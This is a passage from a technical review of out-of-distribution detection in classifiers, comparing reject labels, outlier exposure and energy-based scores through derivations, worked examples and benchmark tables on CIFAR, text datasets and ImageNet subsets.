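| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 12.1% | 0.1 ± 0.06% | 97.6% | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 17.3% | 0.22 ± 0.12% | 96.2% | 99.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.7% | 0.13 ± 0.14% | 99.6% | 99.93% |
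| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 42.9% | 40.46 ± 11.96% | 86.9% | 85.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 57.5% | 9.27 ± 4.62% | 83.4% | 97.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 49.8% | 23.37 ± 5.30% | 86.5% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 12.1% | 13.26 ± 14.74% | 95.7% | 90.03% |

The gains on scenes are very large. At a threshold that catches 95% of the Places365 pictures, the CIFAR-10 network with a reject label rejects about 22 of every 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1,730 for the one with outlier exposure. But the CIFAR-100 network gains little or nothing on house numbers and noise. On house numbers, the difference in FPR95 is a fifth of the standard deviation, and AUROC is lower than with outlier exposure. On noise, both measures are worse, and the standard deviation of FPR95 is larger than its average, so some runs must have worked well and others badly. A wider network had an FPR95 of only 0.72%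 on the same noise. Thulasidasan and colleagues counted rivals within one standard deviation as equal and printed their own figures in bold in all these rows, so the bolding makes the results look more one-sided than they are.

More seriously, the figures for outlier exposure come from Hendrycks and colleagues' own paper. The two networks had the same architecture, but Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned classifiers that were already trained, and they scored inputs by softmax confidence. The gap between 17.3% and 0.22% may come from the rejection label, the scoring method, the training schedule or the choice of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues later trained the methods under the same conditions and found much smaller differences.

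Thulasidasan and colleagues also took the figures for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector from the literature. For the CIFAR-100 network with Tiny ImageNet as the unknown inputs, they list an FPR95 of 55.9% for ODIN and 18.7% for the label. On another architecture, they list 29.7% for a version of the Mahalanobis detector that wasn't tuned on each test set, and 12.1% for the label. They ran softmax confidence themselves. With Places365 as the unknown inputs, a CIFAR-100 network had an FPR95 of 55.2% using softmax confidence and 29.6% using the label, but only the network with the label had trained on outliers.

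These experiments nevertheless refute the strong form of the earlier objection. A network with a reject label, trained with only web pictures as outliers, rejected scenes, house numbers and noise that were not in its training data, at least when it had only ten known classes. Adding a label therefore does not necessarily lead to the failure that Lee and colleagues found when they used house numbers as outliers.

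The original outliers came from Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew after critics found offensive pictures in it. In *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022) instead trained the label on synthetic outliers, which they made by pasting a patch of one training image into another and distorting the result.

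### Text classification

The results on text were more mixed. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to classify 20 Newsgroups posts by topic, TREC questions into 50 types, and film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. Passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, served as outliers. In each table cell, the first figure is outlier exposure's FPR95 and the second is the reject label's, again with OOD as the positive class.

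| OOD test set | 20 Newsgroups | TREC | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentences from an inference test) | 12.5% / 3.9% | 4.2% / 12.0% | 33.4% / 20.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 18.6% / 1.8% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 32.6% / 0.7% |
| Multi30K (picture descriptions) | 3.2% / 0.8% | 0.3% / 8.3% | 33.0% / 70.9% |
| WMT16 (texts for translation) | 2.0% / 1.4% | 0.2% / 4.7% | 17.1% / 31.6% |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 3.9% / 0.8% | 0.4% / 0.0% | 11.3% / 0.1% |

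The label wins all five comparisons for newsgroup posts but loses three of the five for questions and two of the five for film reviews. Its worst result is on picture descriptions, where the sentiment network has an AUROC of 70.7%, against 88.3% for outlier exposure. One possible explanation is that the network learned to recognise outliers partly by their length. TREC questions, SST sentences and picture descriptions are all short, whereas encyclopedia passages and online reviews tend to be long, so such a network would reject long reviews easily and let short descriptions through. Thulasidasan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

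The near-perfect result for SST with IMDB also has a drawback. Both datasets contain film reviews, so "positive" and "negative" are the right labels for IMDB reviews too. A sentiment classifier that rejects 95% of IMDB reviews has detected a change in style or format, but it is rejecting inputs it should be able to classify.

### The energy score

While the reject label was recovering its reputation, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that requires no extra output at all. The name comes from statistical physics, where states with low energy are more probable. If −f_k is the energy of assigning label k to an input, the softmax has the same form as the physicists' formula for the probability of a state. The energy of the input itself is then minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The energy score reverses the sign, so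 that it is higher for inputs that look in-distribution:

S(x) = log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

The photograph has the logits 2, 1 and 0, and the teapot has the logits −8, −9 and −10. Both have a softmax confidence of 0.67, but their energy scores are 2.41 and −7.59.

Liu and colleagues also wrote out the relation between the two scores. If f_max is the largest logit, then

log(softmax confidence) = f_max − S(x)

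The log of the softmax confidence, f_max − S(x), is 2 − 2.41 = −0.41 for the photograph and −8 + 7.59 = −0.41 for the teapot. Both f_max and the energy score S(x) tend to be high for ID inputs, but their difference is small because S(x) always lies between f_max and f_max + log K. With ten classes, they differ by at most 2.3. Softmax confidence depends only on this difference, while the energy score also reflects how high the logits are overall.

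In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 on a CIFAR-10 network, so confidence barely distinguished them. Their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

Liu and colleagues argue that ID inputs have high energy scores because ordinary training raises the correct logit, and therefore the energy score, of the training images. This is broadly right. If training adjusted the logits directly, each step would raise the correct one by exactly as much as it lowers all the others together. For example, it might turn the logits 0, 0 and 0 into 4, −2 and −2, which would raise the energy score from 1.10 to 4.00. But the loss depends only on the differences between logits. A network could add 50 to every logit for one input and subtract 50 for another, shifting their energy scores by the same amounts, without changing any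 probability or the loss.

Liu and colleagues' statement that the energy score is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs needs a qualification. One can define a density from the energy, but ordinary classifier training does not fit that density to the data. The energy score works on a trained classifier because of how networks happen to behave, which the loss alone does not guarantee.

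The energy score needs no retraining, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same, and the user can set the threshold on ID data. Liu and colleagues also tried a version with a temperature T, T × log(Σ exp(f_k/T)), and found that detection got worse as T rose from 1 to 1,000. At very high temperatures, this score ranks inputs by their average logit, and ordinary training does not directly raise that average on ID images.

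Liu and colleagues' main results, averaged over six OOD test sets, are below. They treat ID inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 figures are not comparable with those for the deep abstaining classifier.

| Method | Trained on outliers | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | no | 51.0% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 75.5% |
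| Energy score | no | 33.0% | 91.9% | 73.6% | 79.6% |
| ODIN | no | 35.7% | 91.1% | 74.6% | 77.4% |
| Mahalanobis detector | no | 37.1% | 93.3% | 54.0% | 84.1% |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 8.5% | 98.3% | 58.1% | 85.2% |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 3.3% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 88.5% |

On CIFAR-10, replacing softmax confidence with the energy score cut FPR95 by 18 points but improved AUROC by only one point. AUROC fell on two of the six test sets, from 88.5% to 85.2% on textures and from 91.9% to 91.0% on house numbers. The energy score was better around the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, but not at every threshold. The Mahalanobis detector did much better on textures, with an FPR95 of 15.0% against 52.8% for the energy score, although it has settings to tune and the energy score has none.

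### Fine-tuning with margins

Since ordinary training leaves the level of the logits free, one can use outliers to set it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a finished classifier with its usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the energy score:

0.1 × [average of max(0, a − S(x))² over ID inputs + average of max(0, S(x) − b)² over outliers]

The penalty is zero once every ID input scores at least a and every outlier at most b. Liu and colleagues chose the two margins on validation data. For CIFAR-10, a was 23 and b was 5. For CIFAR-100, a was 27 and b was again 5. (The main text of the paper swaps the two ranges of candidate values, but the appendix has the chosen values right.)

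Suppose the house number in the earlier example were a training outlier. Its energy score of 7.11 would be 2.11 above its margin, giving a squared term of about 4.5. The CIFAR-10 picture's score of 11.19 is 11.81 below its margin, giving a squared term of about 139. So at the start, the penalty pushes ID scores up much harder than it pushes outlier scores down.

Fine-tuning used Tiny Images as the outliers and took ten passes over the ID data, or about six minutes on one graphics processor. Average FPR95 was 3.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure, and 47.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.1%. Much of the improvement on CIFAR-100 came from house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 65.9% to 29.0%. Fine-tuning hardly changed the original network's classification error, which went from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100.

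This was a fairer comparison than the one for the deep abstaining classifier, because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both methods on the same data with the same learning rate and batch sizes. However, they used only one random seed. Training on outliers also did not give the best result on every test set. On a resized version of the LSUN scenes, the fine-tuned CIFAR-100 network had an FPR95 of 64.8%, whereas the Mahalanobis detector reached 21.2% without training the network on outliers.

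It is possible to work out what the penalty would achieve with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Suppose that ID images and outliers are equally common in training, and that an input x is in-distribution with probability p. An energy score of s, somewhere between the margins, then has the expected penalty

p(23 − s)² + (1 − p)(s − 5)²

which is lowest at s = 5 + 18p. An input that is certainly an outlier should score 5, one that is certainly in-distribution should score 23, and an even chance should give 14. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved the general result and showed that the network can reach these scores without giving up the best possible class probabilities, because moving all K logits together changes only the energy. The ideal score is a strictly increasing function of p, so it ranks inputs exactly as a binary discriminator between ID inputs and training outliers would.

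AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive, so it allows a rough comparison between energy fine-tuning and the deep abstaining classifier on the two test sets that both papers used. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the abstaining classifier scored 99.5% on house numbers and 99.9% on Places365, against 99.4% and 97.5% for energy fine-tuning. With CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning led on house numbers, at 95.4% against 85.4%, but the abstaining classifier led on Places365, at 94.0% against 89.7%. Neither method is clearly better on these figures, and their training differed in too many ways to tell what caused the differences.

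### The reject probability as an energy score

The two methods look quite different, since one adds an output and the other only adds up existing ones. But a little algebra shows how closely they are related. In a (K+1)-way softmax, the reject probability is

p_(K+1) = exp(f_(K+1)) / (exp(f_(K+1)) + exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

The sum over the K known classes equals exp(S(x)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(f_(K+1)) gives

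p_(K+1) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(x) − f_(K+1))) = σ(f_(K+1) − S(x))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The log-odds of rejection are therefore the reject logit minus the energy score.

Suppose three known classes have logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the reject logit is 1.2. The exponentials of the class logits are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 9.41, so the energy score is log 9.41 = 2.24. The reject logit minus the energy score is −1.04, so the reject probability is σ(−1.04) = 0.26. A softmax over all four logits gives the same probability: exp(1.2) is 3.32, and 3.32 / (3.32 + 9.41) = 0.26. If all three class logits were lower by 3, the energy score would be −0.76 and the reject probability would rise to 0.88, but a softmax over only the three classes would still give the first class a probability of 0.79.

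Now suppose that the reject logit is a constant c for every input. Then p_(K+1) = σ(c − S(x)), which falls steadily as the energy score rises. Rejecting when p_(K+1) ≥ δ is the same as rejecting when

S(x) ≤ c − log(δ/(1 − δ))

With c = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the detector rejects every input whose energy score is 1.2 or less. Changing c only moves the threshold, so it doesn't affect AUROC or FPR95. In 1990, Matan and colleagues gave their digit recogniser a fixed "none of the above" output, which therefore ranks inputs in exactly the same order as the energy score that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020.

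Mohseni and colleagues' network fits the same formula. The sum of its five reject probabilities equals the probability of a single reject label whose logit is the logarithm of the sum of the five exponentials. The log-odds of rejection are then the energy score of the reject outputs minus that of the known classes. Their loss also divides neatly. For an outlier with target r,

−log p_r = −log(total reject probability) − log(r's share of that total)

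The first term is what a single label would contribute, and the second only sorts the outliers among the five labels.

### The same algebra in generative adversarial networks

The algebra had already appeared in a different field. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) wanted to train classifiers with very few labeled images, as few as 20 handwritten digits in one experiment. They added a (K+1)th class called "generated" and assigned it to the images from the GAN's generator. They could then also use unlabeled real images, by training the network to recognize that each belongs to one of the K real classes, without specifying which.

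They split the (K+1)-class loss into two parts. For an ID input with correct class y, it is

−log p_y = −log(p_y / (1 − p_(K+1))) − log(1 − p_(K+1))

The first part is the ordinary K-class loss, since p_y / (1 − p_(K+1)) is the probability of y once the reject label is excluded. The second part, together with −log p_(K+1) on generated images, is the loss of a model that separates real images from generated ones. With the logits of the earlier example and the first class correct, the total loss is 0.54, of which 0.24 comes from the first part and 0.30 from the second.

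Salimans and colleagues also pointed out that K+1 logits are one more than the softmax needs. Subtracting the same amount from all of them changes no probability, so one can subtract the reject logit and fix it at zero. The probability that an image is real then becomes

D(x) = Z(x) / (Z(x) + 1), where Z(x) = exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)

The energy score S(x) is the logarithm of Z(x), so D(x) = σ(S(x)). The discriminator of a 2016 GAN therefore already used Liu and colleagues' score, passed through a sigmoid.

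Their analysis also shows that in the ideal solution, with equal numbers of real and generated images, Z(x) is the density of real images at x divided by the density of generated ones. If outliers replace the generated images, the energy score becomes the logarithm of the ratio of ID density to outlier density. An input that is nine times as common among ID inputs as among outliers should have an energy score of log 9, or 2.2, and a reject probability of 0.1. The score therefore depends on the choice of outliers as much as on the ID data. An input that is rare among both can still score as in-distribution if it is rarer among the outliers.

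### What a learned reject logit adds

A reject logit that varies with the input gives each input its own energy threshold. For example, two inputs that both have class logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 have the same softmax confidence and the same energy score. But if the reject logit is 1.2 for one and 3.0 for the other, their reject probabilities are 0.26 and 0.68.

This is possible because the class logits omit some of the information in the features. If the last layer turns 128 features into ten logits, the features can change in at least 118 independent directions without affecting any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) built a reject logit from this kind of lost information, without using outliers or retraining the network. The method finds the directions in which the features of the training images vary most, and measures the length of the part of a new input's feature vector that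 lies outside them. It multiplies this length by a constant, chosen so that the result is on average as large as the largest class logit, and uses the result as the logit of an extra class. The score is the softmax probability of that class. Wang and colleagues noted that it ranks inputs exactly as the extra logit minus the energy score does. On an ImageNet network, the method's AUROC averaged 90.9% over four OOD test sets, compared with 86.6% for the best older score they tested.

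One can also learn the threshold from ID data. Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, added a reject output to a finished classifier and trained it to rank second on every training image, below the correct class but above all the others. For example, the reject logit might be 1.2 when the class logits are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Every known class is wrong for an input from an unknown class, so they hoped the reject logit would then be the highest. They also mixed the internal features of images from two different classes and trained the network to give the mixtures the reject label, because a rule learned only from images of known classes may not work for unknown ones.

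The extra output adds little when the class logits can change as well. In a network with a linear last layer, subtracting the reject logit from all K+1 logits gives another network of the same kind, with a reject logit of zero. In the running example, the logits become 0.8, −0.7, −2.2 and 0, the energy score becomes 1.04, and the reject probability is still 0.26. Every such network with a learned reject label is therefore exactly equivalent to a K-output network that uses the energy score. The deep abstaining classifier and Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier can represent the same class probabilities and rankings of inputs.

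The two methods differ in training, mainly in how they penalize the energy score. With the reject logit at zero, the reject label's loss on an outlier is log(1 + exp(S(x))), and on an ID input it adds log(1 + exp(−S(x))) to the ordinary K-class loss. For a training outlier with an energy score of 7.11 and an ID picture with a score of 11.19, these penalties are 7.11 and 0.00001, so the reject label pushes mainly on the outlier, while energy fine-tuning pushes mainly on the ID picture. The reject label's penalty also never reaches zero, whereas the squared penalty in energy fine-tuning is zero once a score passes its margin. These differences can affect how quickly a network learns and how it treats inputs unlike any in its training, but with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, both penalties produce the same ranking.

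## The scores compared under equal training, 2022

By 2021, researchers had three main ways to train a classifier on outliers: outlier exposure, energy fine-tuning and the reject label. To find out how much these methods differ, Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each would predict if it minimised its loss perfectly. They then trained the methods on the same data with the same network and, for the most part, the same schedule.

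### What an ideal network predicts

Suppose that a share p(i) of the training inputs are in-distribution and the remaining share, p(o), are outliers. Let p(x|i) and p(x|o) be the probability densities of an input x in the two groups. Multiply each density by its group's share, and call the results u = p(i)·p(x|i) and v = p(o)·p(x|o). By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is in-distribution is

p(i|x) = u / (u + v)

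A binary discriminator estimates this number. An ordinary classifier estimates p(k|x,i), the probability that x belongs to class k given that it is in-distribution.

Now give every outlier the label K+1. A training input x then has the known label k with probability p(i|x)·p(k|x,i), and the reject label with probability 1 − p(i|x). Call these label probabilities w_1 to w_(K+1). If the network predicts q_1 to q_(K+1), its average cross-entropy loss at x is

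−(w_1 log q_1 + … + w_(K+1) log q_(K+1))

Because the weights add up to one, this is lowest when every q_k equals w_k. The ideal network therefore predicts

p_k = p(i|x)·p(k|x,i) for each known class k, and p_(K+1) = 1 − p(i|x)

Suppose an input is equally likely to be in-distribution or an outlier. If it is in-distribution, it is a cat with probability 0.8 and a dog with probability 0.2. The ideal output is then 0.4 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and 0.5 for the reject label.

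The reject output alone thus estimates the same quantity as a binary discriminator. Its ideal value depends on how common x is among ID inputs and among outliers, but not on how the ID inputs divide into classes. Dividing the K class probabilities by 1 − p_(K+1) gives the ordinary classifier's probabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.2 in the example.

### Three scores from two quantities

Let c(x) be the largest of the K probabilities p(k|x,i), which is the softmax confidence of an ideal ordinary classifier. A network with a reject label offers two obvious scores:

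s1(x) = 1 − p_(K+1) = p(i|x)

s2(x) = largest p_k among the known classes = p(i|x)·c(x)

Lee et al. and Thulasidasan et al. used s1, while Dhamija et al. used s2. If the OOD inputs come from the same distribution as the training outliers, no score can beat s1, because it ranks inputs by p(x|i)/p(x|o), and rejecting those with the lowest ratio catches the most OOD inputs for any given share of ID inputs wrongly rejected. The score s2 is high only when the input looks in-distribution and the classifier gives one class a high probability.

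Outlier exposure has no reject output. It trains the K class probabilities to be uniform on outliers, so its ideal prediction needs a separate calculation. With probability p(i|x), the training input x is in-distribution and has label k with probability p(k|x,i). Otherwise it is an outlier, and the target is 1/K for every class. With equal weight on the ID and outlier terms, the average loss at x is the sum over the K classes of

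−[p(i|x)·p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K] · log q_k

The brackets again add up to one, so the ideal q_k is the bracket itself. This is Theorem 2 of Bitterwolf and colleagues. The detector then uses the largest class probability as its score, which is

s3(x) = p(i|x)·[c(x) − 1/K] + 1/K

A network trained by outlier exposure therefore also estimates whether an input is in-distribution, but mixes this estimate with its certainty about the class. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) had assumed the same mixture in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, when they combined a classifier with a separate discriminator. The 2022 theorem shows that outlier exposure leads to this mixture without a separate discriminator.

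One can also compute s3 from a network with a reject label by adding p_(K+1)/K to the largest known-class probability, so all three scores can be compared on the same trained network.

Theorem 3 covers energy fine-tuning, whose ideal score always increases with p(i|x), as in the example with margins of 5 and 23. Energy fine-tuning and the reject probability are therefore equivalent detectors in the ideal case, while outlier exposure is a different detector.

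### Where the rankings differ

The table works out the scores for four inputs with K = 10.

| Input | Probability of being in-distribution | Largest class probability, c(x) | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.345 |

Input A is probably in-distribution, but its class is unclear. Input B is more likely to be an outlier, but if it is in-distribution, its class is almost certain. The first score ranks A above B, and the second reverses that order. Input C certainly belongs to a known class and D probably doesn't, yet s3 ranks D above C, while s2 ranks C slightly higher.

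The scores s2 and s3 rank inputs differently much less often than s1 and s2 do. The score s3 exceeds s2 by (1 − p(i|x))/K, which is at most 0.1 with ten classes and 0.01 with a hundred. They can order two inputs differently only if the inputs' s2 values differ by less than this maximum.

The scores s2 and s3 both rank inputs by p(i|x)·(c(x) + t), with t = 0 for s2 and t = −1/K for s3, because subtracting the constant 1/K from s3 leaves p(i|x)·(c(x) − 1/K). As t grows, c(x) matters less and the ranking approaches that of s1. *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness* (Delić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2024) subtracts the largest known-class probability from the reject probability to get an outlier score. This amounts to t = 1, which ranks A above B, as s1 does.

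The scores also differ in how they depend on the assumed share of outliers. Meinke and colleagues showed that changing this share adds the same constant to the ideal discriminator's log-odds for every input, so it doesn't change the order of inputs under s1, but it can change their order under s2. Suppose one input has p(i|x) = 0.9 and c(x) = 0.5, and another has 0.5 and 0.8. The first scores higher under s2, at 0.45 against 0.40. If ID inputs become nine times as common relative to outliers, their p(i|x) values rise to 0.99 and 0.90, and the second input scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.49. A user of s2 or s3 therefore has to treat the weight of the outliers in training as part of the score.

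Bitterwolf and colleagues also describe a case in which s3 fails completely. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin differs by country, but the other is the same everywhere, so the ideal classifier gives every country a probability of 1/K for a photograph of the common side. The training outliers are poker chips, and outlier exposure trains the network to give every country 1/K for these too, so both kinds of picture get the same score. More training would not help, because the loss on a common-side photograph, averaged over the countries, is the same as the loss on a chip, and telling the two apart would not lower it.

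A reject label solves this problem easily because a poker chip looks nothing like a coin. With s1, the common side scores close to 1 and the chip close to 0. With s2 and 20 countries, the common side scores only 0.05, while a chip with p(i|x) = 0.01 scores at most 0.01. So s2 works here as long as the discriminator gives chips a very low p(i|x).

### The methods side by side

The known classes came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The outliers were 8.9 million varied web photographs from OpenImages, which Bitterwolf and colleagues shrank to the size of CIFAR images. All the networks had the same 40-layer design. Most trained for 100 passes over the ID data, with two outliers for every ID image. Energy fine-tuning instead started from an ordinary classifier that was already trained and ran for only ten passes, so its results are less comparable than the others.

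Bitterwolf and colleagues also built the shared binary discriminator, a network with K class outputs trained only on ID images and one more output trained to separate ID images from outliers. The outputs share all earlier layers. The score s2 is the discriminator's probability that an image is ID, multiplied by the largest class probability.

The table shows FPR95 for CIFAR-10 with ID as the positive class, so random guessing would give 95%. The average covers seven test sets: the four that follow it in the table, 300 photographs of classrooms, and two kinds of random noise. It leaves out the held-out OpenImages pictures in the last column, because they come from the same source as the training outliers.

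| Training | Score | Average | House numbers (SVHN) | Faces (CelebA) | Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | softmax confidence | 53.01 | 47.87 | 76.00 | 53.44 | 60.43 | 63.71 |
| Energy fine-tuning | s1 | 18.59 | 10.39 | 0.15 | 53.98 | 65.60 | 1.44 |
| Outlier exposure | s3 | 15.20 | 9.58 | 0.45 | 42.33 | 54.05 | 3.46 |
| Reject label | s1 | 18.83 | 2.36 | 1.04 | 56.41 | 72.00 | 0.05 |
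| Reject label | s2 | 16.52 | 7.51 | 6.26 | 44.57 | 55.16 | 1.65 |
| Shared discriminator | s1 | 19.56 | 4.65 | 0.87 | 53.93 | 77.50 | 0.04 |
| Shared discriminator | s2 | 16.00 | 8.56 | 1.83 | 42.79 | 58.80 | 0.61 |

Training on outliers matters far more than the choice of method. It cuts the average from 53% to between 15% and 20%, and the methods that use class information are within 1.4 points of one another. The reject label gets 16.63% with s3, almost the same as with s2, as expected from the small difference between the two formulas. Over five training runs, outlier exposure averaged 15.5% (standard deviation 0.3), while the reject label averaged 16.0% (0.6) with s2 and 19.2% (0.3) with s1. The choice of score for the reject label therefore makes a real difference on CIFAR-10, but the 0.5-point gap between outlier exposure and the reject label with s2 may be due to chance.

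The last two columns show why s1 is best in theory but not on average. On new pictures from OpenImages, which match the training outliers, s1 makes almost no mistakes and clearly beats s2, as expected. On CIFAR-100, the same network accepts 72.00% of the unknown images with s1 and 55.16% with s2. An ordinary classifier trained without outliers accepts 60.43%, so with s1, training on millions of outliers made the detector worse at near OOD. The network's class probabilities still carried useful information, which s1 leaves out.

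One likely reason is that a discriminator can separate CIFAR from OpenImages partly by how the pictures look, regardless of content. CIFAR-100 pictures look like CIFAR-10 pictures, so the discriminator accepts them as in-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw an extreme version of this. When in-distribution images and outliers had been resized by different methods, the discriminator reached 100% accuracy in training, but what it learned did not work on other test sets.

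### The reversal on CIFAR-100

With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the order of the two scores changes. Average FPR95 is 31.14% for the reject label with s1, 33.32% with s2, 35.03% for outlier exposure and 35.91% for energy fine-tuning. (CelebA drops out of the average here, because "man" and "woman" are CIFAR-100 classes.)

s1 does better than s2 only because of the house numbers, of which it accepts 11.58%, compared with 37.06% for s2. Without that test set, s2 would do better, accepting 32.6% compared with 35.1% for s1. s2 also has the higher average AUROC, at 90.5% compared with 88.4%. The reversal therefore depends on one test set and one measure, although it recurred over five training runs.

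s1 again does poorly on near OOD inputs. When it accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images, it also accepts 93.94% of CIFAR-10 images, which is hardly better than guessing. The shared discriminator on its own accepts 95.25%, slightly worse than guessing. The reject-label method with s2 accepts 84.50%. The ordinary classifier accepts 80.55%, fewer than any of the methods trained on OpenImages, so the outliers did not help with these inputs.

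### Other outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison in three other settings. Two used Tiny Images as the outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the third, the known classes were nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet, and the outliers were the rest of ImageNet's thousand classes. Averaged over all five settings, FPR95 was 60.83% for ordinary training and 19.53% for outlier exposure. The reject label had an FPR95 of 19.29% with s1 and 19.58% with s2, and the shared discriminator had 18.89% with s1 and 18.35% with s2. The small differences among the methods trained with outliers hardly justify preferring one over another, and no method was best in every setting.

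Under equal training, the reject label loses most of the advantage over outlier exposure that Thulasidasan and colleagues had published. Comparisons with unequal training still produce large gaps. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) classified apple-leaf diseases and used 1,600 ImageNet-style photographs as outliers. On pictures of flowers, AUROC was 0.999 with an extra class, 0.952 with energy fine-tuning and 0.826 with outlier exposure. Shah leaves the extra class out of the ranking because it had labelled outliers, but the other two methods trained on the same outliers. The extra-class network started from general ImageNet weights, whereas the other two methods fine-tuned a finished leaf classifier, and outlier exposure did so at a much lower learning rate. Because of these differences in training, the gap can't be attributed to the extra class alone.

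The source of the outliers had a much larger effect. When Tiny Images replaced OpenImages, the share of CIFAR-100 pictures that a CIFAR-10 network with s1 accepted fell from 72.00% to 24.75%, and s2 was only slightly better, at 24.13%. Both CIFAR collections come from Tiny Images, so a discriminator can no longer rely on a difference in style. (The networks trained on Tiny Images also used simpler data augmentation, though this is unlikely to explain so large a change.)

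Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained with only house numbers as outliers, as Lee and colleagues had done when they tested the reject label. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the reject label again detected house numbers perfectly, but this time it did not fail on everything else. With s1, its AUROC on classroom scenes was 89.4%, compared with 91.7% for outlier exposure. Lee and colleagues had reported 5.6% on a larger set of scenes from the same collection. The two studies used different networks, but the new result suggests that the label itself did not cause the earlier failure.

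Still, the label did poorly with s1, averaging an AUROC of 83.6% over seven test sets, compared with 89.6% for s2 on the same network. An ordinary classifier averages 85.2% on these sets, using its results from the Tiny Images experiment. (Its row in the table for house numbers appears to be a copy with the columns out of order.) With poor outliers, s1 can therefore be worse than no outlier training, while s2 falls back on the classifier's confidence. But s1 had a better FPR95 than s2, at 54.3% against 63.0%, so even here s2 wasn't better on both measures.

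Uniform noise is an even poorer source of outliers. Its density is the same everywhere, so the ratio p(x|i)/p(x|o) is proportional to p(x|i), and an ideal discriminator trained against noise ranks inputs by the density of the ID data. This helps explain the poor record of detectors that reject inputs with a low estimated density. A network can also separate photographs from noise without learning much about what distinguishes one photograph from another. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, and its average AUROC on other test sets was 45.9%. Two generative models that estimate the density reached 57.1% and 58.0%.

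### One network or two

The scores s2 and s3 depend only on p(i|x) and the class probabilities, so one could train a discriminator and a classifier as separate networks and multiply their outputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared separate networks with the shared network, again using OpenImages as the outliers. The table gives average FPR95.

| Known classes | Training | Discriminator alone (s1) | Discriminator and classifier (s3) | Classification accuracy |
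|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | separate | 23.49% | 21.40% | 95.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | shared | 19.56% | 16.06% | 95.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | separate | 32.50% | 41.94% | 77.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | shared | 31.86% | 33.06% | 77.35% |

Sharing a network between the classifier and the discriminator improves detection in every case, most of all for CIFAR-100 with the combined score. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the improved discriminator. When Bitterwolf and colleagues paired the shared network's discriminator with the separately trained classifier, FPR95 was 15.96% for CIFAR-10 and 33.38% for CIFAR-100, about the same as for the fully shared network. Learning to classify the known classes seems to give the discriminator features that reflect a picture's content, not only its style.

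They also conclude that sharing improves the classifier, but the evidence is weak. Over five runs, the shared network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged 77.11%, slightly below that of the single ordinary classifier in the table. However, its softmax confidence became a much better detector on CIFAR-10, with FPR95 falling from 53.01% to 29.34%, even though the loss on the class outputs involved no outliers.

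The shared network is closely related to a network with a reject label. Salimans and colleagues had shown for GANs that the (K+1)-class loss splits into an ordinary classification loss and the loss of a binary discriminator. Bitterwolf and colleagues train the shared network on the sum of the same two losses. The only difference is that the network with a reject label computes the log-odds for "in-distribution" as the energy score minus the reject logit, whereas the shared network has a separate output for them. Their similar performance is therefore unsurprising.

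Bitterwolf and colleagues see one practical advantage of the separate output in its ability to learn from ID images without class labels. They kept the labels of only a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images but trained the discriminator on all the images. The shared network reached an accuracy of 86.65% and an average FPR95 of 28.43% with s1. Outlier exposure, which trained only on the labelled tenth, had an accuracy of 72.53% and an FPR95 of 86.41%. Salimans and colleagues had used unlabelled images directly with a reject label in 2016, although Bitterwolf and colleagues write that this cannot be done.

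### What the equivalence leaves open

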